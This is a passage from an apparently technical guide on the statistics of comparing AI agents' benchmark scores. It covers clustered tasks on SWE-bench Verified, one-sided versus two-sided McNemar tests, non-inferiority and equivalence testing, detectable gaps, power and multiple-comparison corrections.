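Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analyzed the public results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified. For the median agent, differences between repositories accounted for 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. That share fell to 1.2% after Qiu adjusted for how hard other agents found each task, so much of it reflects task difficulty.

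Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks and compared each agent's score on them with its score on all 500. When the 40 tasks were drawn at random, the standard deviation of the difference was 7.1 points. When 20 tasks came from each of two repositories, it was typically 1.25 times as large, so those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 40/1.25², or 26, random ones. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly more precise than drawing 40 at random, because only ten repositories have five or more tasks and this design covers most of them.

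Templates have a much stronger effect. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of the same school maths problem from a template, and Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for the model tested. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. At that ρ, doubling the problems per template from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

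Qiu also shows that cluster corrections can fail badly when tasks come from few repositories. A bootstrap that resampled whole repositories produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. Ignoring the clusters gave 83% coverage with one repository. Qiu instead estimates ρ from the published results of earlier agents and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This brought coverage to 94% or 95% on the concentrated subsets. But ρ ranges from under 1% to about 7% across agents, so the widened interval suits a typical agent better than an unusual one.

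MacKinnon and colleagues recommend two other precautions. The first is to take the critical value from a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, which raises it from 1.96 to 2.20 for 12 repositories. They warn that this is often not enough, and suggest almost always running a wild cluster bootstrap as well. For the gap between two agents, the simplest version randomly flips the signs of all the differences in a repository together, much like the permutation test by task family in *FDE-Bench*. Twelve repositories allow 4,096 combinations of signs, but five allow only 32, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least six clusters, just as the exact McNemar test requires at least six discordant tasks.

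Qiu treats the 500 tasks as the whole population, but generalising to other software projects requires treating the 12 repositories as a sample. When clusters differ in size, m in the design effect is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen task, which is about 129 on SWE-bench Verified. With a ρ of 0.034, the design effect is about 5.4, so the full 500 tasks carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. The standard error for an agent with a 34.4% pass rate rises from 2.1 points to 4.9. This figure is rough because 12 repositories give a poor estimate of how much projects differ.

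For a comparison, the ρ that matters is the ρ of the differences dᵢ. It is probably smaller than the ρ of the scores, because a repository that is hard for both agents lowers both pass rates. Even a small ρ can change the conclusion, though. If the 300 tasks of A and B came from 12 repositories of 25 tasks each, and the differences had a ρ of 0.03, the design effect would be 1.72. The standard error of A's five-point lead after one run would rise from 2.2 points to 2.9, and the p-value from 0.024 to 0.09, or to 0.11 with the t distribution.

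## When is a one-sided test justified?

McNemar's test, like the z-test and Fisher's test, is normally two-sided, so it can reject equal pass rates whichever agent is ahead. A one-sided test can reject them in only one direction, which the analyst chooses beforehand. If the result goes in that direction, the p-value is usually half as large, which on a small benchmark is often enough to make a non-significant lead significant.

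### Why the p-value halves

A two-sided test of agents A and B has the null hypothesis p_A = p_B. An analyst who only wants to know whether A is better can instead test the null hypothesis p_A ≤ p_B against the alternative p_A > p_B. This null includes every case in which B is better, but a false positive is most likely when the agents are equal, so the analyst calculates the p-value for that case. In the exact McNemar test, where b tasks favour A and c favour B, the p-value is the probability of b or more heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

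The two-sided test also counts splits that favour B just as strongly. Because coin tosses are symmetric, those splits have the same total probability, so the one-sided p-value is exactly half the two-sided one. For the 30–15 split between A and B, the p-value falls from 0.036 to 0.018. For D and E, with five discordant tasks that all favour D, it falls from 0.0625 to 0.031, below the 5% threshold. If B had won 30–15, the one-sided p-value for "A is better" would be 0.992, and no lead for B could be significant under this test.

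Halving the two-sided p-value only approximates the one-sided p-value when the null distribution is skewed, as in a test of one agent's pass rate against 70%. The analyst should then add up the probabilities in the relevant tail instead. The chi-squared form of McNemar's test squares the difference, which removes its direction. The one-sided version therefore uses z = (b − c)/√(b + c) and, at the 5% level, compares it with 1.645 instead of 1.96.

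### What a one-sided test saves

For 80% power, the expected z has to exceed the critical value by 0.84, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Expected z grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so the number needed is proportional to

(z_critical + 0.84)².

The number of tasks needed is proportional to the square of the sum of the test's critical value and the z-score for the desired power. At the 5% level and 80% power, this square is 7.85 for a two-sided test and 6.18 for a one-sided test, so the one-sided test needs 21% fewer tasks, or about 237 instead of 300. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) gives the two-sided formula, which ignores the very small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. Benchmarks usually have a fixed number of tasks, and with the number fixed, switching to a one-sided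 test raises power from 80% to 88%.

A one-sided test is not justified if the analyst chooses its direction after seeing which agent leads. If the agents are equally good, testing at the 5% level will find A significantly better 5% of the time and B significantly better another 5%, so the real Type I error rate is 10%. AFNI's *Sidenote on sidedness*, a set of slides from a brain-imaging software project, likewise explains that two uncorrected one-sided tests have the same false positive rate as one two-sided test at twice the level. The exact McNemar test is conservative, which reduces the error rate slightly. With 45 discordant tasks, the one-sided test rejects when the split is 29–16 or wider, which happens 3.6% of the time in each direction, or 7.2% in total.

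The data can validly choose the direction of a one-sided test if the test is run on separate data. Wilson (2026), in *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling*, estimates effects on one half of the data, uses those estimates to choose the direction of each test, and runs the tests on the other half. That makes sense in his setting, where he needs the first half to fit a model anyway. It is a poor choice for comparing two agents on one benchmark, because it leaves only half the tasks for the test, while a one-sided test needs only 21% fewer tasks than a two-sided test for the same power. A comparison with 80% power in a two-sided test on all the tasks would have about 62% power with this method.

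### The dispute over directional claims

When a two-sided test is significant, researchers report that the agent with the higher score is better, not just that the agents differ. Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, argues that the p-value should match this claim. A two-sided p-value refers to the claim that there is some difference, so using it for a directional claim understates the evidence and misses more real differences. Rubin also holds that researchers with no prediction can run a one-sided test in each direction, both at the 5% level, as long as they treat the two directional hypotheses separately.

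This is compatible with the 10% error rate, which refers to a different error. Each of Rubin's claims has at most a 5% chance of being a false positive, while the chance of making one or the other when the agents are equal is 10%. *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) reviews the dispute and cites two statisticians whose arguments support Rubin. Laurence Freedman argued that a researcher only risks an error in the direction of the conclusion, and John Tukey argued that two true averages are never exactly equal. If Tukey is right, only one of the two claims can be false, and the chance of making that claim is at most 5%.

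That defence is weaker for a leaderboard. Two agents whose true pass rates differ by a hundredth of a percentage point are practically equal, yet this procedure would declare one of them the winner in about 10% of comparisons. About half of those winners would be the better agent, but only by chance, so the result wouldn't help someone choose between them.

Opponents also object that a result in the other direction would still matter. Celia Lombardi and Stuart Hurlbert, whom Gillibert and colleagues cite, point out that a one-sided test cannot detect an effect opposite to the expected one, and that adding a second test doubles the error rate. Supporters reply that a researcher can still describe a surprising result and test it on new data. They ask whether the opposite result would change the decision. John Overall made this argument about drug regulation, where a drug is kept off the market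 whether it is worse than a placebo or just no better.

A more practical objection is that readers usually cannot verify when the analyst chose the direction. A one-sided p-value of 0.03 looks the same whether the analyst chose it before or after the run. Preregistration, a dated public record of the planned analysis, settles this if it states the direction and that the test will be one-sided. Without it, a reader can double the p-value. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *One-tailed or two-tailed?*, calls the two-sided version more standard but finds it hard to take a strong stand, given the other problems with p-values.

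Gillibert and colleagues want researchers to control the error in each direction separately, typically at 2.5%. A one-sided test at 2.5% has the same threshold as a two-sided test at 5%, so switching to it after seeing the data doesn't make significance easier to reach. The 21% reduction in sample size disappears too. At the 2.5% level, A's lead over B is significant (p = 0.018) and D's lead over E is not (p = 0.031).

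### Can an added component only help?

*Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) lists two usual justifications for a one-sided test: the direction of the effect is certain, or only one direction has consequences. Either belief can be wrong. Developers who add a tool, a planner or a review step to an agent may feel sure it can only raise the pass rate, but such additions have lowered it in several cases.

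*SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran et al., 2026) used one language model to find the faulty code in a repository and write a diagnosis for a separate repair agent. Across ten combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, this raised the pass rate by an average of 4.4 points, but the pass rate fell in two of them. For those two, a one-sided test for improvement could have shown only that there was no significant gain. Low-quality diagnoses seem to be part of the explanation. With Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, the pass rate on the tasks with the worst diagnoses was below the 61.6% that the agent reached without any diagnoses.

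In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), adding a planning stage lowered the success rate by 6.8 points (p = 0.003), and the estimate stayed negative no matter which single task was left out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, dropped by 7.6 points when models ran in a multi-agent scaffold and by 8.3 points in one that splits up the input and merges the answers.

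A result in the unexpected direction can also expose a fault in the evaluation. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) preregistered one-sided tests of whether language models withhold more medical information from patients than from doctors. Five models went in the predicted direction, but GPT-5.2 appeared to withhold more from doctors because it returned no text for a third of their questions, nearly always after hitting the output limit. Gringras had planned to exclude empty outputs, and without them GPT-5.2 also went in the predicted direction. Judged only by the one-sided p-value, the model would have seemed to show no effect.

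A small harm can also appear as a significant benefit. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* describes a case in which the true effect is about 0.3 standard errors in the wrong direction, yet a one-sided 5% test finds a significant benefit 2.6% of the time. In the comparison of A and B, an effect of that size would lower the pass rate by about 0.7 points. The belief that a component can only help is therefore a poor reason to use a one-sided test on agents. A better reason is that the developers will discard the component unless it helps, though even then they would probably want to know if it did harm.

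### Questions that have only one side

Some questions are one-sided regardless of which result anyone expects. For example, a company may decide to use an agent only if its true pass rate is above 60%. It would reject the agent at 55% or at 30%, so the null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 60%. If the agent passes k of n tasks, the p-value is the binomial probability of k or more passes at a true rate of exactly 60%.

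*LLM4DS* (Nascimento, Guimaraes and colleagues, 2024) used one-sided tests to compare four AI assistants' success rates with fixed thresholds. Each assistant had up to three attempts at each of 100 data-science problems. ChatGPT solved 72, significantly more than 60% (p = 0.008) but not significantly more than 70% (p = 0.38). The paper suggests that the assistants have trouble sustaining a 70% success rate, but a non-significant result does not show that. With 100 problems, an assistant needs 78 successes to be significantly above 70%, and one with a true rate of 75% would get that many less than 30% of the time. The paper also tested against 50% as the level of "random chance", but guessing would not solve half of a set of coding problems. A threshold should come from a requirement, such as the pass rate at which an agent saves more work than it creates.

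Another one-sided question is whether a model has become worse after developers compress it or speed it up, for example by storing numbers at lower precision. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the exact one-sided McNemar test for this. They acknowledge that others may see the one-sidedness as a limitation, but defend it as deliberate because they are looking only for degradation. When Llama 3.1 8B ran on different hardware and scored 0.14 points higher, p was 0.92, as expected for an improvement.

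The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test affects one of the paper's main findings. Storing part of Llama 3.3 70B's working memory at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.29 points on 20,282 questions. On the pooled questions, the one-sided test gave p = 0.025, while a two-sided test would give 0.0502. The one-sided value is fair here because it was clear before the run that the check was looking for degradation. But a non-significant result from such a test doesn't show that a model has not degraded. On 50 tasks, the test would miss most real losses, and the lower-precision version would usually pass because the benchmark was too small.

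### Non-inferiority: is the cheaper agent good enough?

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable loss in exchange for lower cost, more speed or some other advantage. The null hypothesis is that the cheaper agent is worse by at least m, and the analyst must reject it before calling the agent non-inferior. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that, for two models on the same data, this means checking that the lower confidence bound on the difference is above −m.

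Suppose a cheaper agent, C, passes 93 of the 300 tasks, compared with A's 96. C alone passes 20 tasks and A alone passes 23. The difference is −1.0 percentage points, and Miller's paired standard error is 2.19 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is

−1.0 − 1.645 × 2.19 = −4.6 points.

C therefore meets a margin of 5 points (p = 0.034) but not one of 3 points (p = 0.18). The ordinary McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.76. The data are compatible with a loss of more than four points, so this result does not show that the agents are equally good, though many readers would take it that way. At the stricter 2.5% level, the lower bound would be −5.3 points and C would miss the 5-point margin too.

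Failing the test doesn't show that the cheaper agent is worse. Even if C were exactly as good as A, it would meet the 5-point margin on 300 tasks only about 74% of the time, and the 3-point margin about 39% of the time. *Stateful CARS* (2026) had this problem with a 10-point margin on 15 tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Four of its agent's six variants failed the test because their intervals were too wide, and the paper leaves the question unresolved. *CoVeR* (2026), on reducing the number of checks a retrieval agent makes, had 2,911 questions in its pooled analysis and met a 2-point margin at the 2.5% level.

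### Choosing the margin

Almost any cheap agent is non-inferior if the margin is wide enough, so the result means little without a reason for the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) says that researchers should set the margin before seeing the data, based on the smallest difference that matters in practice. Its own 2-point margin has a weaker basis, the smallest difference that a comparison on its 2,000 items could show. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites clinical trials with margins of 8 points for antibiotic treatment in children and 12 points for HIV drugs. Those margins reflect medical judgements and are no guide to what an agent's users can tolerate. A 5-point margin on 300 tasks allows a true loss of almost 15 tasks, which is A's entire observed lead over B.

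*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compares two compressed coding models on 542 tasks. The smaller model solved 366 tasks, including 48 that the larger one did not, and the larger model solved 363, including 45 that the smaller one did not. The larger model used about twice as much energy per solved task. The lower bound on the smaller model's advantage was −2.4 points, which is within the 3-point margin. Patodiya discloses that she chose this margin after seeing the data. One reason she gives for it is that it is below 5.2 points, the smallest gain she measured from the larger model at equal compression.

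The lower bound does not depend on the margin, so readers can compare it with their own margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports its results this way, giving the smallest margin that each comparison would have met. It calls these figures "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects without declaring equivalence. For C and A, the data similarly rule out a loss of 4.6 points or more. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests that stay valid when the analyst chooses the margin after seeing the data. These tests replace p-values with e-values, a different measure of evidence.

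### Equivalence: two one-sided tests

Non-inferiority allows the cheaper agent to be much better, whereas equivalence rules out a large difference in either direction. Developers might test for equivalence when they move an agent to new software and want its behaviour to stay the same. The standard method is TOST (two one-sided tests). One test has the null hypothesis that the difference is −m or lower, and the other that it is +m or higher. The analyst declares equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two p-values.

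Using two one-sided tests here does not double the error rate. The true difference cannot be both below −m and above +m, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) also gives the same rule in terms of intervals, where the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

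The table applies this rule to three comparisons. Differences and intervals are in percentage points, and the p-values come from the two-sided exact McNemar test.

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | p for a difference | Equivalent within ±5? | Equivalent within ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 5.0 | 1.3 to 8.7 | 0.036 | No | No |
| C minus A | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.6 | 0.76 | Yes | No |
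| Patodiya's smaller model minus the larger | 0.55 | −2.40 to 3.51 | 0.84 | Yes | No |

Patodiya's smaller model is non-inferior at a margin of 3 points. It is not equivalent at ±3 points because it could be up to 3.5 points better, which is no drawback for someone deciding whether to use it to save energy.

A difference can also be significant and still small enough to count as equivalent to zero. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, running models in ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning and actions, changed their safety scores significantly (p = 0.017 after correction). The change was still equivalent to zero within ±2 points, which the paper uses as the smallest difference that could affect a decision to deploy a model. By contrast, *The Organization of Inference* compared two set-ups on 40 tasks with a margin of ±10 points and estimated a difference of −10.0. The p-value for equivalence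 was 0.50, as it must be when the estimate falls exactly on the margin.

Researchers often claim equivalence without running any such test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. C and A likewise have different results on 43 of the 300 tasks, so a user who switches to the cheaper agent may find that it fails some of the tasks that mattered most to them, even though the pass rate hardly changes.

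## How small a difference can a few hundred tasks detect?

On 300 tasks, A's five-point lead over B is just significant, while the one-point gap between C and A could reflect a real loss, a small gain or no difference. Before running a comparison, testers can calculate the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap the benchmark can reliably detect. By convention, this means detecting it with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

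### From discordant tasks to a detectable gap

Let π be the share of discordant tasks, δ the true gap in pass rates and n the number of tasks. Each task adds 1, 0 or −1 to one agent's lead. The square of that number is 1 on discordant tasks and 0 on all others, so its mean is π and the variance per task is π − δ². For A and B, π is 0.15 and δ² is 0.0025, which is small enough to ignore, so the standard error of the measured gap is about √(π/n).

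As in the comparison of one-sided and two-sided tests, 80% power requires a true gap 0.84 standard errors above the critical value, which is 1.96 here:

δ_min ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(π/n) = 2.8√(π/n).

| Tasks | Discordant share | Detectable gap | The same gap in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 5.6 points | 28 |
| 300 | 15% | 6.3 points | 19 |
| 89 | 20% | 13.3 points | 12 |

Solving for the number of tasks gives n = 7.85π/δ². If 15% of tasks are discordant, detecting a five-point gap takes about 470 tasks, a three-point gap about 1,300, and a one-point gap nearly 12,000.

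The detectable gap depends on the pair of agents as well as on the benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about methods for answering questions on long videos. Adding evidence to a model's input changed the result on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a 3.0-point gain from this method was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames. Testers planning a comparison therefore need a guess at π, which they can take from earlier runs of similar agents.

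Multiplying the formula by n gives the detectable lead in tasks, 2.8√m, where m is the number of discordant tasks. When m is below eight, this lead is larger than m, which is impossible. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has a similar problem. It uses a 1% level, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42, and states that two systems that disagree on 25% of the 26 items in one language need a 34-point gap to be detectable. But two such systems can't be more than 25 points apart. It is still right not to rank systems within a language, because the exact test can't reach the 1% level with six or seven discordant items.

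Miller gives a version for repeated attempts:

δ_min = 2.8√((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n).

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' pass probabilities, σ_A² and σ_B² are each agent's variance on a single attempt at a task, averaged over tasks, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per task. In his example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

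Miller also calculates that 969 questions can detect a three-point gap, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That calculation sets both attempt variances to zero, which isn't possible in an agent evaluation. With one attempt per question and the variances from his other example, detecting the same gap would take about 3,900 questions.

### Advertised gaps are usually smaller

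Liu and colleagues report that the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified span 8.8 points. The median pair of neighbouring agents differs by one task and has 61 discordant tasks, meaning tasks that only one of the two agents solved. The smallest detectable gap for that pair is 4.4 points, half of the span. Detecting a true gap of one task in 500 would take about 240,000 tasks at the same discordant share. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 734,000 tasks per agent if each agent received a separate sample.

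Gaps between cheap and expensive agents are larger, but many are still too small for small benchmarks to detect. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) examined seven agent benchmarks with 33 to 307 tasks. On each, they kept the runs that no cheaper run equalled or beat, then tested whether each step up in price brought a significant gain in accuracy. It did not for 27 of the 35 steps. On 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini, the best run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks than a run that cost $34.16, but that lead of 14.6 percentage points was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On USACO, which has 307 programming problems, all four steps brought significant gains.

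Srinivasan and Menzies also calculate the smallest gap that could be significant on each benchmark. The exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant tasks, so a gap below 6/n on n tasks cannot be significant. This minimum is 2.0 points on 307 tasks, 12.5 on 48 and 18.2 on 33. It applies only when the weaker agent passes no task that the stronger one fails. With 25% of tasks discordant, the detectable gap on 48 tasks is about 20 points.

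Small gaps can also depend on how a benchmark weights its tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated the scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified with equal weight for each of the 12 repositories. Of the 45 pairwise gaps, 38 changed by at least one point and 31 by at least two. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would not show which weighting is right.

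### The resolution ratio

Kotawala used the power calculation to check published rankings. For each pair of models, he calculated N*, the number of questions that would give 80% power if the true gap equalled the observed one. The resolution ratio is q = N/N*, where N is the actual number of questions, and he calls a pair unresolved when q is below 1.

Kotawala's first dataset comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard and has 40 pairwise comparisons among five models on four tests. Of these, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to two points, four of the ten with gaps between two and five, and none of the 23 with larger gaps. The second dataset covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were unresolved, and the count rose to six when Kotawala treated the test's 14 subjects as clusters. One of the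 two additional pairs was 6.6 points apart, but specific subjects accounted for much of that gap.

In the MMLU-Pro results, the discordant share strongly affects how many questions are needed to detect a gap. The top two models differed on 3% of the questions, so detecting their gap of 1.2 points required only about 1,700 questions. The fifth and sixth differed on 26%, so detecting their larger gap of 1.9 points required about 5,800.

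Both leaderboards test question answering, not agents, so their fractions of unresolved pairs are weak evidence about agent leaderboards. The formula still applies to agent benchmarks, which have far fewer items.

For a single pair, q only restates the p-value. It equals z²/7.85, so q ≥ 1 means the same as z ≥ 2.8, or p ≤ 0.005. Kotawala concedes this but answers that q is easier to interpret and that corrections for clusters or for many comparisons just multiply N*. Those are fair reasons to use q when deciding how much larger a benchmark should be. They are weaker reasons to use it when judging a ranking, because N* relies on an observed gap that may be mostly noise. The label "unresolved" can also mislead, since it covers some significant differences, such as the one between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro, which has a q of 0.92 and an exact p-value of 0.008.

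### Calculators and the factor of two

Kotawala also warns about a shortcut for planning paired comparisons. The analyst gets a sample size from a calculator for independent samples and multiplies it by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' results. In his example, the true pass rates are 65% and 60%, r is 0.3, and the correct number of paired questions is 1,028. According to Kotawala, a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all give 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515.

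The shortcut fails because 736 is based on the variance of one model's score. The difference between two scores has about twice that variance before the correction for pairing. A comparison with 515 questions would have about 51% power instead of 80%.

Kotawala's list of affected tools needs checking, however. In pwr, the function for two proportions divides the sample size by two in its power formula, so it returns 1,471 per group and the shortcut gives the right answer. Analysts can test their own calculator with the same example. It should return about 1,470 per group for independent samples, and if it returns 736, they need to double the result.

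### Significant, but below the detectable gap

A's five-point lead over B on these 300 tasks is significant (exact p = 0.036), even though it is smaller than the detectable gap of 6.3 points. An observed lead is significant from about 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points here. The detectable gap is the true gap that would produce a significant lead 80% of the time. It has to be larger, about 2.8 standard errors, because chance can make the observed lead smaller than the true gap. A's q is 0.65. A true five-point gap would need about 463 tasks for 80% power.

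A test can still detect gaps smaller than the detectable difference. Such gaps are missed more often than found only when they are below about 70% of the detectable difference, where power drops under 50%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* overstates this by describing all gaps below the detectable difference as more often missed than found.

When power is low, significant results exaggerate the true gap, because only unusually large leads pass the threshold. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. They call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. The table gives both for 300 tasks, 15% of them discordant, using the normal approximation. The third column is the average size of significant leads, whichever agent they favour.

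| True gap | Chance of significance | Average significant lead | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 5.3 points | 5.3 | 11% |
| 2 points | 15% | 5.5 points | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 3 points | 27% | 5.7 points | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 5 points | 61% | 6.4 points | 1.3 | under 0.1% |
| 6.3 points | 80% | 7.0 points | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the exaggeration ratio always falls as power rises. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that, in comparisons of classifiers, the ratio grows as test sets shrink, true gaps narrow and the models agree less. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated that the clinical trials it studied had a median power of 13%, which implies an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9.

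To use the table, an analyst needs to assume a plausible true gap based on evidence from outside the data. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a survey in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference was well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Similarly, if A were B with an added tool, and such tools had usually gained about two points, a significant five-point lead would be unsurprising and would probably greatly overstate the true gap.

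*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of these measures for designing studies or interpreting results. It favors alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. With 45 discordant tasks, that is a lead of 15 tasks, which is A's lead. The critical effect size is easier to report because it requires no guess about the true gap, and it shows that any significant lead had to be at least five points. It doesn't show how much of A's lead to discount, which requires outside information.

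### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result is compatible with every gap inside the confidence interval, so it does not show that two agents are equal. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites an estimate that around half of research papers wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect.

A non-significant difference between two agents does not show that they are equal. No neighbours in the top thirty of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard differ significantly, so treating neighbours as equal would make the first agent equal to the thirtieth. Yet Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 194 of the 435 possible pairs, before any correction for the number of tests, when chance alone would produce about 22.

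Data can support the claim that two agents are equal only when equality is compared with a stated alternative. Equivalence tests do this with a margin. Halsey also describes the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. C trailed A by 1.0 point with a standard error of 2.19. This result is 4.8 times as probable if the agents are equal as if C is five points worse, but only 1.4 times as probable as if C is three points worse. Both ratios are below 8, where moderately strong evidence starts by a convention that Halsey cites.

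The detectable difference is also not an upper limit on the true gap after a non-significant result. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that a confidence interval can include effects that the test had a very high chance of detecting. If A had won 29 of the discordant tasks and B had won 16, A's lead of 4.3 points would not have been significant. The 95% interval would have run from just below zero to 8.7 points, well above the detectable difference of 6.3 points.

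### Power calculated from the observed gap

Some analysts respond to a non-significant result by calculating the power the test would have if the true gap equalled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey show that this "observed power" depends only on the p-value and so adds no information. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%. Observed power is about 61% for A and B, and about 7% for C and A.

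When a test finds no significant difference, high observed power also isn't evidence that the agents are equal. Higher observed power means a lower p-value and therefore stronger evidence against equality. Low observed power doesn't show whether the estimate is precise. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) gives two medical results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and observed power of 7%, though one estimate is very imprecise and the other is a precise estimate of almost no effect. Likewise, an agent's deficit of 1.0 point with a standard error of 2.19 has the same observed power as a deficit of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.219. The first confidence interval runs from −5.3 to 3.3 points and the second from −0.5 to 0.3, so only the second rules out a loss large enough to matter.

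The criticism does not apply to every power calculation made after a run, because the source of the assumed gap matters more than when the calculation is made. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) objects to treating calculations made before a study as sound and later ones as suspect. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculations after the data are in, provided the assumed effect comes from outside those data.

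Planning a new comparison around the largest gap in an earlier one can make the new study too small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimates that detecting the widest gap it observed would take about 20 runs of each agent, but warns that choosing the gap after seeing the data exaggerates it. It recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. Gelman and Carlin caution that true effects may be smaller still, in which case the study will probably miss them. That is acceptable for a team choosing an agent, because a gap that small wouldn't change its decision. But the study may be too small for researchers who want to know whether a new component works at all.

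## What changes when many agents are compared at once?

A's lead over B has an exact p-value of 0.036, which is significant at the 5% level if A and B are the only agents compared. But a leaderboard of ten agents has 45 pairs. If all ten agents were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly by chance, and we couldn't tell from the results alone that those differences weren't real. Analysts therefore make each test stricter as the number of tests grows, or limit the number of tests in advance.

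### How false positives accumulate

When its null hypothesis is true, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across ten independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This chance is called the familywise error rate, and the set of tests is called the family.

Comparing five agents in pairs also takes ten tests, but these tests are not independent because each agent appears in four of them. If all five agents are equally good, the chance of at least one false positive (the familywise error rate) is about 29%. This equals the chance that the highest and lowest scores differ significantly, since no other pair can be further apart. With ten equally good agents, the rate is about 63%. False positives tend to occur together because an agent that scores high by luck can have a significant lead over several others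 at once. Ten pairwise tests and ten independent tests both produce half a false positive on average, but when there is at least one, the pairwise tests produce about 1.7 and the independent tests about 1.2.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, compared with the 26.5% expected if the six tests were independent.

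### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, here 0.05, by the number of tests, m, and rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.05/m chance of being rejected. The chance of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, and at most m of the null hypotheses are true, so the familywise error rate is at most 5%.

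Suppose a tester compares A with B and four other agents and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.036 and 0.30. The p-value for the comparison with B is 0.036. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the smallest p-value is significant.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The largest faces a threshold of 0.05.
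3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

In the example, 0.001 is below 0.01 and 0.012 is below 0.0125, but 0.020 is above 0.0167. Holm's procedure therefore finds two significant differences.

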